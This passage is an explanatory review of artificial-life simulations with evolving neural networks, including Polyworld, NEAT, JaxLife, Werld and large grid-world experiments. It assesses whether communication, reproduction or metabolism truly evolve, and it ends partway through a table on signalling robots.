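# Can artificial-life simulations with evolving neural networks produce language, reproduction or energy-dependent organisms?

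## What these simulations are and what would count as a result

Artificial life is the study of life-like processes by building them, mostly in software. One branch simulates whole populations. A programmer fills a simulated world with a few dozen to tens of thousands of simple individuals, called agents, that sense their surroundings, act, and can reproduce and die. Each agent has a small neural network, a set of arithmetic units joined by weighted connections, that turns what the agent senses into what it does. The simulator builds this network from the agent's genome, which is heritable data that offspring receive with random copying errors. Food or some other resource is scarce, so some agents leave more descendants than others.

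Neuroevolution changes neural networks by mutation and selection. Most neural networks in use today instead learn by gradient descent, which measures a network's error on a task and slightly adjusts every weight to reduce it. The simulations discussed here assign no task, so there is no right answer from which to measure an error, and the interest is in what emerges anyway. Enthusiasts have hoped for language, reproduction and organisms that depend on energy. A programmer can also write a crude version of any of these directly into the rules, so claims about them need careful reading.

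### One agent, one time step

*The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg et al., 2025) describes a modern world of this kind in enough detail to follow a single agent through it. The world is a grid of up to 1,024 by 1,024 cells, with hills, water that flows downhill, and two other resources called energy and biomass.

A time step begins with the agent's sensors. They supply its age, its health and the resources it carries, along with whatever resources lie in its own cell. Depending on the experiment it may also have a compass and a crude form of sight, a seven-by-seven patch of the map in colour with the differences in height. The simulator scales these readings to lie between −1 and 1 and passes them through the agent's network, which has roughly 10,000 to 25,000 adjustable numbers. Out comes one value z for each possible action, and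 a standard formula turns the values into probabilities:

p(a) = e^(z_a/T) / Σ_b e^(z_b/T)

The simulator then draws one action at random in those proportions. The temperature T sets how random the draw is and mutates along with the weights.

An agent can take nine actions: rest, turn clockwise, turn anticlockwise, step forward, attack the cells in front, eat water, eat energy, eat biomass, and reproduce. Each action uses a little energy and water, and rest uses the least energy. The water returns to the landscape, but the energy is lost, and new energy grows slowly on biomass that lies free on the ground. An agent that uses more than it has loses health quickly. Attacks and ageing also reduce health, and the loss from ageing grows until it kills the agent. When health reaches zero, the agent dies and everything it carried drops into its cell, where a neighbour, possibly its killer, can eat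 it.

When the draw comes up "reproduce", the action works only if the agent holds enough resources to supply a child. The simulator then places a new agent directly behind the parent, gives it a fixed amount of the parent's resources, and copies the parent's weights to it. The simulator also adds a random number to each copied weight, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.03, so a weight of 0.50 usually becomes a value between 0.47 and 0.53. The networks do not learn during a lifetime, so this noise is the only source of new behaviour. The founding agents get random weights. A full run repeats the cycle two million times.

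Other simulated worlds run on much the same cycle but differ in their details. They include the early Polyworld, which Yaeger introduced in *Computational Genetics, Physiology, Metabolism, Neural Systems, Learning, Vision, and Behavior or PolyWorld*, and the recent open-source project that nocodemf describes in *Werld*.

### Scores and survival

In evolutionary computing, the experimenter usually decides before the run how to score success, and the program breeds from the high scorers. *Evolving Neural Networks through Augmenting Topologies* (Stanley and Miikkulainen, 2002), for example, describes evolving networks to compute exclusive-or, which outputs 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise. The program ran each network on the four possible inputs, added up its errors to get E, and gave it a fitness of (4 − E)². A perfect network scores 16, and one that always answers 0.5 has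 a total error of 2 and scores 4.

Bejjani and colleagues start from the standard mathematical model of a game with several players. It usually has a set of agents, a set of states, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of the next state, and a reward function. They remove the reward function and add a function Γ(s), which lists the agents alive in state s and their parents. Nothing in the resulting model rates the agents, though some have descendants and others don't.

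*Creativity in Evolution* describes a family of models, going back to one by Barricelli in 1957, in which individuals compete for limited resources such as computer memory or processing time. It argues that this limit by itself favours individuals that outcompete their neighbours. The physicist Norman Packard called this intrinsic adaptation, as opposed to extrinsic adaptation, which is driven by a written score.

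Channon and Damper, in *Perpetuating evolutionary emergence*, call selection by a score artificial and selection by pressures that arise among the agents natural. They argue that only natural selection can produce anything the designer did not foresee. A score selects for what its author specified, so if something else is favoured during a scored run, the pressure favouring it must have arisen among the agents. They also repeat a point from earlier researchers who had tried to evolve schooling in artificial fish, that writing a score that captures schooling may be at least as hard as designing the fish's controller by hand.

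The argument is sound up to a point, but survival is a less neutral criterion than it sounds. Channon and Damper themselves call the conservation of energy in Polyworld an implicit fitness function. A designer who makes food scarce has already decided that good foragers will prosper, and leaves only the method of foraging to evolve. The two kinds of selection can also occur in one run. For example, Polyworld may use a hand-written score to restock the world until the population can replace itself through births.

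### How a network can grow

In each experiment by Bejjani and colleagues, all agents share one wiring plan and mutation changes only the strengths of the connections, which limits what any descendant can compute. The networks also have no loops, so they retain nothing from one time step to the next, and an agent cannot combine two signals that arrive one after the other. Evolving the architecture means letting mutation change which neurons and connections exist, which can remove these limits.

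Stanley and Miikkulainen's method, NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies), evolves the structure of a network, even though a fully connected network can in principle approximate any continuous function. They argue that if networks start tiny and keep new parts only when the parts prove useful, evolution has few numbers to search through at any moment.

A NEAT genome is mainly a list of connections. Each entry, or gene, contains a connection's start node, end node, weight, on/off switch, and a serial number called the innovation number. For example, in a network with input nodes 1 and 2 and output node 3, gene 1 could connect node 1 to node 3 with weight 0.7, and gene 2 could connect node 2 to node 3 with weight −0.5.

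An add-node mutation splits an existing connection. If it splits gene 2, NEAT switches that gene off, creates node 4, and adds two genes. Gene 3 runs from node 2 to node 4 with weight 1, and gene 4 runs from node 4 to node 3 with the old weight, −0.5. With these weights, the network behaves almost as it did before. An add-connection mutation joins two nodes that had no link, with a random weight. It might join node 1 to node 4 in one descendant, as gene 5, and connect the output back to node 4 in another, as gene 6, making a loop that gives the network a little memory.

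One counter serves the whole population, and a gene keeps its number in every descendant that inherits it. If the same structural change occurs twice in one generation, both copies get the same number. This bookkeeping pays off when two parents mate. Networks can do the same job with their hidden nodes listed in different orders, and crossing a parent that lists them as A, B, C with one that lists them as C, B, A can produce a child with C, B, C, which has lost A altogether. NEAT avoids much of this damage by lining up genes with the same number:

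| Innovation number | Connection | Parent X | Parent Y | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 → 3 | on | on | matching |
| 2 | 2 → 3 | off | off | matching |
| 3 | 2 → 4 | on | on | matching |
| 4 | 4 → 3 | on | on | matching |
| 5 | 1 → 4 | on | absent | disjoint |
| 6 | 3 → 4 | absent | on | excess |

For each matching gene, the child takes one parent's version at random. Gene 5 is disjoint because Y lacks it but its number falls within Y's range. Gene 6 is excess because its number is higher than any in X. The child takes disjoint and excess genes from the fitter parent. If X has the higher score, the child gets the link from node 1 to node 4 and no loop. If the parents tie, the choice is random.

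New structure often does harm at first, before its weights have had time to adjust. NEAT therefore sorts genomes into species and makes the members of a species share their fitness, so that newcomers compete mainly with their own kind. The distance between two genomes is

δ = c₁E/N + c₂D/N + c₃W̄

where E and D count the excess and disjoint genes, W̄ is the average difference in weight between matching genes, and N is the number of genes in the larger genome, which can be set to 1 when both have fewer than 20. In most of their experiments Stanley and Miikkulainen set c₁ and c₂ to 1 and c₃ to 0.4. If the matching weights of X and Y differ by 0.5 on average, the parents are 1 + 1 + 0.2 = 2.2 apart. That is under the threshold of 3.0, close enough for one species.

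Much of NEAT depends on a fitness score, which it uses to identify the "fitter parent" at mating and to share fitness within a species. A free-running world has no such score, so a designer who uses NEAT there can keep the genome, the innovation numbers and the two structural mutations, but needs another way to decide which genes a child gets and how new structure survives its early generations, when it may not yet help. Designers commonly make every neuron and connection use some of the agent's energy, so a larger brain has to help the agent enough to make up for the energy it uses.

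### Built in and evolved

A feature of a simulation is built in if the designer wrote it into the world's rules, and evolved if it was absent at the start and spread by selection. In Bejjani and colleagues' simulation, the "reproduce" action, the resources each step uses and death from old age are built in. A habit of building up biomass before trying to reproduce would be evolved if it appeared and spread, because the founders' random weights did not encode it.

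The biologist Thomas Ray made a similar distinction when he presented Tierra, a world of self-copying computer programs with no neural networks. In *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, Ray writes that synthetic life has to evolve structures or processes "not designed-in or pre-conceived by the creator". He also says he wrote the first self-copying program by hand, so copying is built into Tierra regardless of what that program's descendants did with it.

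Many cases fall in between, because designers often supply a mechanism and leave its use open. Werld's agents come with up to 16 broadcast channels and a ready-made routine for producing offspring, despite the claim on its page that "nothing's hardcoded". The agents can evolve a use for the channels and a time for breeding. That could still be an interesting result, but a smaller one than evolving communication or reproduction itself.

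Calling a trait "evolved" requires evidence that it was absent at the start and that it spread by selection. Absence is fairly easy to check by looking at the founders. Selection is harder to establish, since a trait can also spread by luck or because it shares a genome with a useful one. The usual control is a shadow run, a copy of the simulation in which chance replaces selection. Formal tests of long-run evolution rely heavily on this control.

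How far a trait has evolved from the starting program also matters, because a trait one mutation away from handwritten code is due in good part to the programmer. At a 2015 workshop in York, Alastair Channon asked the field for complex behaviours that arise through evolutionary change rather than from a handful of mutations in a hard-coded ancestor.

### Three ladders

Words like "communication" and "metabolism" cover achievements of very different difficulty, so a report can accurately describe an easy one under a headline that suggests a hard one. It helps to rank the possibilities by difficulty.

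The simplest form of communication is a single signal, an output of one agent that changes another agent's behaviour and was selected because it does so. For example, agents in the world of Bejjani and colleagues have a heritable colour that others with vision can see. If some agents came to avoid red ones, redness would carry information, but it would become a signal only once red agents left more offspring because others avoided them. The next level is a repertoire of several signals with distinct meanings, such as one for food and one for danger. An experimenter can test for this by playing each signal to an agent in otherwise identical circumstances and checking whether the responses differ appropriately. Language also requires a shared system whose parts carry meaning and combine to express new messages, so a large set of unrelated calls would not qualify, however useful. Agents that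 had met "food, left" and "danger, right" would have to respond correctly to "food, right" on first hearing it.

At the simplest level of reproduction, an agent's network selects a built-in "reproduce" action and the simulator does the copying. Geb, the world that Channon and Damper built, has such an action among its five. At the next level, the timing has evolved, so that networks choose the action when their stores are full or, if reproduction takes two agents, when a mate is in front of them. The highest level is self-replication that nobody wrote, which requires that the thing being copied does the copying itself and that this ability arose without an author. Tierra's programs copy themselves, but a person wrote that ability into them, so they rank above any agent with a "reproduce" action and below the highest level.

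In most evolutionary simulations, the genome is a passive record that the simulator copies according to built-in criteria. Ray argued that if organisms do not copy themselves, the mechanisms of selection must also be fixed in advance, and the organisms are not free to find their own ways of being fit.

Most of the distinctions about energy come from the philosopher Margaret Boden, whose *Is Metabolism Necessary?* (1998) separates three senses of "metabolism". The weakest is dependence on energy, which any running program satisfies because cutting the power destroys it. A stronger sense requires each individual to have its own limited supply of energy, which its activities use up. The strongest, which Boden takes to be the biologist's, requires the organism to use matter and energy to build and maintain its own body.

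Simulations usually start with a simulated energy packet, a counter that falls with activity and rises with food, and the agent dies when it reaches zero. A more demanding design makes agents gather conserved matter. In the world of Bejjani and colleagues, the total biomass never changes, every agent needs a fixed amount of it to exist, and a parent has to collect a surplus before it can have a child. One agent's growth therefore leaves less matter available to the others, which need not happen with a simple counter. The most demanding standard is a body that the system itself builds and repairs. An agent whose body is an entry in the simulator's memory has nothing of its own to repair, however strictly the simulation tracks energy and matter. Boden goes further and holds that no purely virtual creature can metabolise in the full sense, though defenders of artificial life in software dispute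 this.

### Open-ended evolution

A simulated world might advance a step or two on any of these ladders and then stop. Whether its evolution keeps going is a separate question, which the York workshop discussed as open-ended evolution. The workshop's report, *Open-Ended Evolution* (Taylor, Bedau and colleagues, 2016), loosely defines an open-ended system as one that is capable of producing "a continual stream of novel organisms" and does not settle into a near-stable state after which nothing fundamentally new occurs. The definition is deliberately loose, because the participants had not agreed on a precise one and concluded that more than one kind of open-endedness is worth studying. A system might keep producing new adaptations or new kinds of entity, or its most complex organisms or the interactions among organisms might keep getting more complex.

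Some definitions of open-ended evolution require complexity to rise. Channon objected that researchers should investigate whether open-ended evolution causes complexity to rise, rather than make it true by definition. He also warned that novelty alone is easy to produce. If the genome is a string of bits and the environment rewards longer strings, new adaptive traits will appear for as long as the computer runs, but no one would find them interesting. He therefore required a sustained increase in some measure of accumulated adaptive success.

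Taylor and colleagues prefer the word "ongoing" to "perpetual" because no finite computer can run forever and no finite run can prove that a quantity would have grown without limit. A researcher can instead report that some measure was still rising at a stated time, or that its ceiling rose when the world was made larger. Taylor and colleagues also hold that neither a single new adaptation nor growth in the complexity of one organism is enough to make a system open-ended.

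## What free-running worlds have shown

No free-running world described here has produced a language, or a way of reproducing that its programmer had not supplied. Several have produced behaviour that nobody programmed. For example, creatures circled food, populations walked inland for supplies and came back, and brains shrank when neurons used a lot of energy. The reliability of each report depends mostly on how many times the researchers ran the world and what they compared it with.

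### Polyworld

In Yaeger's Polyworld (1994), creatures move around a flat plane where food appears at random. Each creature sees one row of coloured pixels, which the simulator renders from the creature's position. Its neural network receives this row, the creature's energy level and a random number. Seven output neurons control seven built-in behaviours: eating, mating, fighting, moving, turning, focusing (narrowing or widening the field of view) and lighting (brightening a patch on the front of the body).

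An early version stored a strength for every pair of neurons, so a network of 200 neurons took 40,000 genes. Yaeger later sorted the neurons into clusters and let the genes describe the wiring between clusters: how dense it is, how disorderly, and how fast it changes with experience. If one cluster has 8 excitatory neurons, another has 10, and the density gene gives 0.25, the simulator makes 0.25 × 8 × 10 = 20 connections between them. About 2,100 genes are then enough for 185 neurons. The strengths themselves start at random in every newborn and change during its life by a version of Hebb's rule:

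new strength = old strength + η(a − 0.5)(b − 0.5)

Here a and b are the activities of the two neurons, each between 0 and 1, and η is the inherited learning rate. A connection grows stronger when both neurons are active or both are inactive, and weaker when only one is active. Evolution in Polyworld therefore acts on a brain's plan and learning rate, whereas in the world of Bejjani and colleagues it acts on finished weights.

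Every behaviour, neuron and connection uses energy, which each creature holds in two stores. An attack drains only the victim's first store. When that store is empty, the victim dies and its second store remains as food, so creatures can get food by killing. Two creatures reproduce when they overlap and both activate their mating neurons strongly enough. The simulator handles the rest of reproduction, and Yaeger calls this machinery "an assumed capability" of the world.

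Many of the populations that evolved made little use of their abilities. In a world whose edges wrapped around, one population ran straight ahead at full speed, constantly trying to eat and mate, and bumped into enough food and partners to survive. Others circled the edge of the plane. On a plane with lethal edges, creatures that Yaeger calls "dervishes" turned in tight, rapid circles, which kept them away from the edges. These behaviours don't require eyes, but in other runs creatures sped up at the sight of something, fled or fought back when attacked, or slowed down on reaching a patch of food. The two most elaborate behaviours, circling food and following other creatures, appeared in only one run, though in tens or hundreds of individuals.

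Yaeger studied the "indolent cannibals" more closely. They stayed near their parents and offspring, and mated with, killed and ate one another. They flourished in versions of the program where parents did not have to give up energy to their young, so every birth added food to the world. When Yaeger made parents supply that energy, the cannibals appeared only in occasional bursts. They still evolved when he removed the food that corpses leave behind, which suggests that the main benefit of staying near relatives was a ready supply of mates and that eating them was incidental.

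Apart from that test, the evidence is observational. Yaeger doesn't say how many runs there were, describes only those in which the population came to sustain itself, and kept changing the program between runs. Nobody had analysed the neural networks of the creatures that followed others, and Yaeger notes that an attraction to bright or moving objects would be enough to produce a swarm. The lighting neuron makes communication possible, but Yaeger had neither found evidence of it "nor sought" any. The simulator also colours a creature bluer the more strongly its mating neuron fires and redder the more strongly it fights, so a creature that avoided red neighbours would be responding to a display that Yaeger had built in.

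### JaxLife

Thirty years later, Lu, Beukman and colleagues (2024) set out to evolve culture and technology in *JaxLife*. They gave agents a capable network from the start, reasoning that basic control and perception need not evolve first. The network combines information about nearby agents, robots and terrain, and a memory unit carries some of it from one step to the next. All agents share this architecture, and only the weights mutate. Eating, moving, reproducing, altering the terrain and sending messages are built in, and a message goes to the sender's nearest neighbours.

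The unusual part of this world is its robots, which neither reproduce nor use energy. A message sent to a robot becomes its program. Lu and colleagues arranged a row of robots by hand so that it computed Rule 110, a simple pattern-making rule that can carry out any computation given enough space. This proves that sophisticated machines are possible in this world, but the agents did not build any.

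Lu and colleagues describe a run with 128 agents and 32 robots that lasted 2¹⁶ (65,536) steps. At first the map looked random. Then the agents altered a diagonal band of terrain so that it produced food, and travelled along it, while robots moved along the same band and raised its fertility. Energy use rose sharply, then fell again when the band later collapsed. Lu and colleagues call this behaviour rudimentary agriculture and tool use. The agents did change their surroundings in an organised way for a while, but the evidence that they used the robots as tools is that both were on the band at the same time. A robot runs whatever program the last message left in it, so agents that happened to broadcast as they walked could also have set robots moving beside them.

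The evidence for communication is communication saliency, the derivative of an agent's action with respect to the messages it receives (∂a/∂m). It measures how much the action would change if the incoming message changed very slightly. Saliency rose slowly over the run in smaller populations but stayed near zero with 256 agents. Lu and colleagues suggest that agents in the large population may have evolved to ignore messages from so many potentially random senders.

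A saliency above zero shows that messages can influence behaviour, but not that they carry information, that anyone benefits, or that selection produced the influence. Suppose an action depends on a message through a = tanh(wm), where tanh is an S-shaped curve that flattens out at −1 and 1. At m = 0 the slope, which is the saliency, equals w. If copying errors raise w from 0.1 to 0.3, saliency triples, even if every message is noise. Weights that start small and receive random errors every generation may well drift upwards in this way, and a shadow run would measure how much.

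The measure can also miss real influence. With w = 1 and m = 3, the slope is only about 0.01, yet changing the message from 3 to −3 would reverse the action. So the near-zero result with 256 agents does not prove that they ignored one another.

The direct test is to switch the messages off and see what changes. Lu and colleagues leave this to future work. They do not say how many times they ran the simulation, and they warn that results "can vary wildly" with the initial conditions.

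### A compass and sixty thousand agents

Bejjani and colleagues ran their world many times under different conditions, with populations of over 60,000 in the largest version. The clearest result comes from a map called Beach, which has land and sea. Agents need water, so those that start on land soon die, while those in the sea multiply. Occasionally an agent wanders ashore, fails to find its way back and dies, leaving its biomass on land. Biomass does not return to the sea by itself, so each such death leaves less of it there. In one run on a 256 by 256 map, the last agent died at about step 185,000.

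The researchers then gave the agents a compass, a sensor that reports which of four directions they face. In a typical run the population shrank as before, but at around step 150,000 some agents began to walk inland, eat the biomass their dead relatives had left and return to the water. Within another 50,000 steps they had cleared the beach, and the population lasted the full two million steps. Bejjani and colleagues call this mining, and count it as having occurred when the free biomass on land falls at least 10% below its peak. They ran each combination of map size and sensor four times:

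| Map size | Starting agents | Compass: mined | Compass: died out | No compass: mined | No compass: died out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 × 1,024 | 32,768 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| 512 × 512 | 8,192 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 256 × 256 | 2,048 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 128 × 128 | 512 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 64 × 64 | 128 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

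The agents had a built-in compass, but they had to evolve the habit of using it to travel back and forth. A larger network cannot explain the difference, because the compass adds only 320 numbers to a network of about 22,000.

Four runs per cell is a small sample, so the researchers added 192 more: 64 with and 64 without a compass on the 128 map, and 32 of each on the 512 map. They analysed these with methods used in medicine for survival times, which compare hazards. A hazard is the rate at which an event happens in runs where it has not happened yet. The compass multiplied the hazard of mining by about 35 (95% confidence interval 14 to 89) and the hazard of extinction by 0.03. Moving to the larger map multiplied the hazard of mining by 6 and that of extinction by 0.04. The fitted model and the survival curves both show mining appearing sooner on the larger map, although one sentence in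 the paper's main text states the opposite.

The researchers divided the same total area and number of founders into 4 large, 16 medium or 64 small worlds, all with compasses, to test whether a large world simply averages out the luck of many small ones. Mining appeared in all 4 large worlds and 15 of the 16 medium ones but became unreliable in the small ones, so averaging does not explain why size helps.

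A simpler effect could still account for much of it. Suppose a small world has a 20% chance of producing a successful miner before it dies out. A world sixteen times the size, if its parts behaved independently, would have a 97% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁶) of producing at least one, whose descendants could then spread across the map. Bejjani and colleagues also mention that a large population has more mutations and that successful mutants spread through it more slowly, which preserves variety. Their experiment does not separate these causes.

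Other checks make it less likely that mining depends on a lucky setting. On the 256 map, runs that began with 128 agents mined as often as runs that began with 8,192, because the populations reached similar sizes within 50,000 steps. Mining appeared in at least three of four runs when copying errors had standard deviations from 0.006 to about 0.079, but populations died out at 0.003 and 0.3. The shape of the land mattered more. On 512 by 512 maps, agents with a compass mined in all four runs on an island and on an isthmus, where walking straight east or west always leads to water. They mined in three of four runs beside a channel and two of four around a lake, where no such simple rule works. Agents without a compass mined in three of four runs on the island, so a compass helps a great deal but isn't necessary.

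A second set of experiments, run in open sea with attacking allowed, compared agents that could see with agents that could not. On the 512 map, sighted populations averaged about 16,300 agents and blind ones about 7,300. Sighted agents spent 53% of their actions eating and 26% moving, while blind agents spent 40% eating and 42% moving. This fits the idea that the sighted agents had evolved to look for food.

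The claim about hunting is weaker. Sighted agents attacked rarely and killed about 0.75 agents per attack at every map size. Blind agents killed only 0.24 per attack on the largest map, but 0.85 on the 128 map, more than the sighted agents there. One attack kills everything in a block of nine cells, so kills per attack is not a success rate, and one blind population averaged 1.07. Blind agents sometimes gathered in dense clusters, where a random attack would hit several neighbours. Kills per attack also does not measure whether killers then eat what their victims drop, as predation would require.

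Halving the damage of an attack made agents attack less often, as one would expect if selection had maintained attacking only while it benefited the attacker. The researchers made no shadow run, but their comparisons with and without a sensor provide much of the same evidence for mining and foraging. The researchers did not test whether agents use one another's colours as signals.

### Werld

Werld is a hobby project that its developer, nocodemf, announced in February 2026. It places 30 agents with small NEAT networks on a web of 800 locations. Each agent has seven outputs for acting and 64 sensory channels, including nearby energy, pheromone trails, other agents, the season and the agent's own state. Nineteen of these channels start with almost no sensitivity, which mutation can increase. A lineage may therefore come to sense things its ancestors couldn't, as nocodemf writes, but the developer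 had already built in those senses and chosen what they would detect.

The ready-made "fork" routine for producing offspring is one of several exceptions to the claim that "nothing's hardcoded". Agents also start with a reflex system, called the cortex, that the program reinforces as the simulation runs. When an agent repeats a "beneficial" sequence of actions, the program turns the sequence into a single compound action that offspring can inherit. Somebody had to write the rule for which sequences are beneficial, and such a rule works much like a reward, even though the code's `compute_reward()` function always returns 0.0.

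The developer, posting as urav (2026), discussed the design with Hacker News readers in *Decided to play god this morning, so I built an agent civilisation*. One reader had answered the announcement with an old story about Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research. In the story, the young Gerald Sussman tells Minsky that he has wired a neural net randomly so that it will have no preconceptions about how to play tic-tac-toe. Minsky shuts his eyes and, when asked why, says he is making the room empty. The story's point is that designers don't remove a system's assumptions by declining to look at them.

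urav accepted that the graph, the energy costs and the seasons were all design choices, and replied: "But those are the physics, not the behavior." On this view selection, and not the programmer, settles whether agents cooperate or attack, and whether they broadcast or stay silent.

The distinction between setting a world's physics and prescribing behaviour is useful, and much of Werld is physics. Its seasons, for instance, don't prescribe any behaviour. Rewarding useful habits is harder to describe as physics, because it shapes how an agent turns experience into action. Physics can also come close to determining a result. For example, every neuron and connection in Werld uses energy at each step, and the developer reports that the survivors of famines had pruned their brains.

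*Primordial Part 1* describes another hobby world, where creatures have evolving bodies and each body part uses energy. The founders had five parts, including a sensor and two anchors for muscles. After 100,000 steps, 95% of the creatures consisted of a core and two mouths, and sensors had disappeared. The designer had not programmed this loss. Evolution favored it because sensors used energy and food was plentiful enough for creatures to drift into it blind.

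The results reported for Werld come from one run of about 12 hours. The population grew from 30 to over 7,000, with more than 18,000 deaths and more than 20 population crises. The developer also reports that agents broadcast hunger or age in messages such as "Young Barron Hungry", but says this basic communication was nothing like structured language.

Even the modest version needs more evidence. An agent's network takes its energy level as an input and produces its broadcasts as outputs, so with almost any weights, including random ones, some output will tend to rise or fall with hunger. An observer who notices this can label that channel "hungry" even if no other agent responds to it. urav told the forum that it had been difficult to work out what the agents were saying, and that after a while a run "can feel cyclical". urav's suggestion to another reader, to run two experiments in parallel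 and compare them, would be a good start.

### Other recent worlds

Several worlds published in 2026 are more carefully documented than Werld, though most are free-running only in part. *Using Transformers for Teaching and Learning via Symbolic Distillation* (Wang, Bulitko and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that graze on a 68-by-68 grid. Living, thinking and acting all use energy, and an agent has a child automatically once it is old enough and has enough energy, provided the world is not full. No score ranks the agents, but before they began to evolve in this world, the researchers used a separate evolutionary search to find a map and settings that would keep agents alive, scoring each candidate world by the sum of its agents' lifetimes cubed.

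Agents in this world can also teach one another. A program records what an agent does in various situations and compresses its behaviour into a short formula, which another agent uses to adjust its network. A formula such as argmax(g←, g↑, g→, g↓, g₊) means "go where there is most grass", where each g is the amount of grass in one direction or underfoot. The symbols have meanings and combine to express new messages, as language requires. But Wang and colleagues wrote the vocabulary, the grammar and the teaching procedure, so the agents did not evolve any of these.

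*TerraLingua* (2026) fills its world with large language models, so language is built in there too. *Microcosmos* (Tensen, Regan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a fast simulator for thread-like creatures in a fluid. The creatures swim and follow chemical trails, but the researchers obtained these behaviours with directed search methods, not by leaving a population to itself. Hamon's thesis, *Towards open-ended dynamics in Artificial Life and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), describes a world closer to that of Bejjani and colleagues. Its agents reproduce locally in a large grid that never resets, and they evolved ways of foraging together that did not exhaust the food.

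Sharma (2026), in *Evolving Self-Organising Agents Without Fitness*, started with a scored population and gradually reduced the score's weight to zero. Evolution stayed active in 7 of 12 runs, with help from two mechanisms. One tightened or loosened the world's constraints to keep survival between 70% and 90%, and the other stored old genomes and reintroduced them when novelty ran low. Without either mechanism, more than 90% of runs failed. A population that the program rescues in this way does not survive entirely on its own. The same is true of populations in Polyworld, which the program restocks, and in *Primordial*, where random newcomers enter after a crash.

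In a later version of Sharma's world, networks could grow, and they went from about 52 to 467 neurons over 5,000 generations. When Sharma capped the networks at 52 neurons, behaviour stopped developing at generation 1,200, which suggests that the growth was useful. Removing up to 80% of the large network's connections did not hurt its performance. Sharma takes this as a sign that processing is spread across the network, but it could equally mean that most of the connections did little. All of these tests used a single random seed.

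### What watching a run can establish

A single run can show that a behaviour is possible under a given set of rules, but not how likely it was. For example, one swarm in Polyworld proves that its rules allow swarms. Watching a run is also a good way to find mistakes, because a population will exploit any free energy its designer has overlooked, as the cannibals did.

In *Neuroevolution Arena*, Ge and Cheng (2026) bred controllers for simulated cells under six conditions, with three separate training runs for each, then froze the controllers and let them compete for territory. In contests among all six types, the winner depended on which training run had supplied the controllers and on the starting conditions. With only one run of each type, they would have seen a clear winner and could not have known that it won by chance.

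Observation is a poor guide to what a behaviour is for, because a striking behaviour may have no effect. Sharma tested this with agents that could release a chemical into their surroundings. In ten runs the chemical worked normally. In ten others the agents spent the same energy to release it, but the program kept it out of the environment. After 50,000 generations, the complexity of the agents' action sequences was 0.068 in both groups. Someone who watched only the normal runs could easily have called the secretions signalling. The comparison is limited, however, because the chemical may have changed which actions the agents took without making the sequences more complex.

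Intervening in a running world can at least show whether agents respond to one another. *Emergent Behaviors from a Large-Scale Life Simulation*, an undated hobby project with up to 2,000 agents, includes a small demonstration in which one agent was held still beside some food and forced to broadcast either "attack" or "feed". A neighbour went round the agent when it broadcast "attack" and approached it when it broadcast "feed". This is better evidence of a response than a correlation between a broadcast and the sender's hunger, because only the broadcast was changed.

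The demonstration involves only one pair of agents, and "attack" and "feed" appear to be the same outputs that make an agent attack or feed, so the neighbour may have been responding to a built-in broadcast of what the sender was about to do. The demonstration also doesn't show that broadcasting helped the sender's lineage, which it must have done to count as an evolved signal. Testing that requires evolving some populations with the channel open and others with it closed, under the same conditions, and comparing how they fare.

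## Controlled experiments on the evolution of signals

Since the 1990s, researchers have compared populations that evolve with and without a working signalling channel. Most of these experiments select agents by a score, such as how much food they find in a fixed time. Signals have evolved many times under these conditions. They tend to be honest when sender and receiver gain from the same outcome. When the two compete, agents evolve to withhold information or send misleading signals.

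### Mates and mushrooms

Werner and Dyer (1991), in *Evolution of Communication in Artificial Organisms*, designed a world where agents needed signals to mate. Females could see and make sounds but could not move, while males could move and hear but were blind. The networks started random, and nobody scored them. A male that responded well to the sounds reached females sooner and had more offspring. Mate-finding improved over the generations, and groups with different "dialects" evolved and competed. The dialects became a barrier to mating. When Werner and Dyer divided the world with a partly permeable wall, a separate group could survive indefinitely despite occasional migrants.

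A female that gives good directions gets a mate, so both sexes benefit from the signal. Cangelosi and Parisi (1998), in *The Emergence of a "Language" in an Evolving Population of Neural Networks*, studied a harder case, in which only the listener benefits. Their agents forage on a grid of 400 cells with ten edible and ten poisonous mushrooms. An edible mushroom adds 10 units of energy and a poisonous one removes 11. An agent always senses the direction of the nearest mushroom but can see what it looks like only from an adjacent cell. At each step the program picks another agent at random, shows it the mushroom as if from close up, and gives the forager that agent's three-bit output. The signaling agent's energy does not change.

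After 1,000 generations, these populations averaged more than 250 units of energy, compared with just over 150 for populations without signals. They did about as well as populations that received correct labels from the program. In one run, most agents came to produce 010 for edible mushrooms and 110 for poisonous ones. Agents in other runs settled on different pairs of signals.

Cangelosi and Parisi explain the helpers' useful labels as a by-product of foraging. In each network, the same five hidden units control both movement and signalling. To forage well, an agent has to respond to all edible mushrooms with one pattern of hidden activity and to all poisonous ones with another. These two patterns also tend to produce different signals. As this explanation predicts, agents in a population where no agent received signals also began to produce consistent labels when their foraging improved.

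If a signal must have been selected for its effect on others, these labels are closer to cues. A cue is information an agent gives off without having been selected to do so, as footsteps reveal a person's position.

### Robots with a blue light

In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots* (2007), Floreano, Mitri and colleagues varied who benefits from a signal. They simulated colonies of ten small tracked robots in a square arena three metres wide, with food near one corner and poison near the opposite one. Both glowed red, and a robot could tell them apart only by driving onto the paper beneath them, which was grey under the food and black under the poison. Each robot also had a ring that could shine blue without penalty. A robot gained a point for every 50 milliseconds on the food and lost one for every 50 milliseconds on the poison, over ten one-minute trials.

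The networks were very simple, with ten inputs connected directly to three outputs, two for the tracks and one for the light. The inputs were contact with food, contact with poison, and the amounts of red and blue light in each of four directions. The genome encoded the 30 connection weights, which started out random, so blue light had no meaning at first.

A robot that lights up at the food helps others find it. But only eight robots fit around the food, so the light also attracts competitors that may push the signaller away. Floreano and colleagues therefore tested every combination of two levels of relatedness and two types of selection. The ten robots in a colony were either clones or unrelated. The parents of the next generation were either the 200 best of 1,000 robots (individual selection) or all the robots in the 20 best of 100 colonies (colony selection). The researchers ran each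 combination 20 times for 500 generations with working lights, and 20 times with the lights disabled.

| Colony members | Selection | Colony score compared with disabled lights | What evolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clones | Colony | Higher | Light on food in 12 runs, on poison in 8 |
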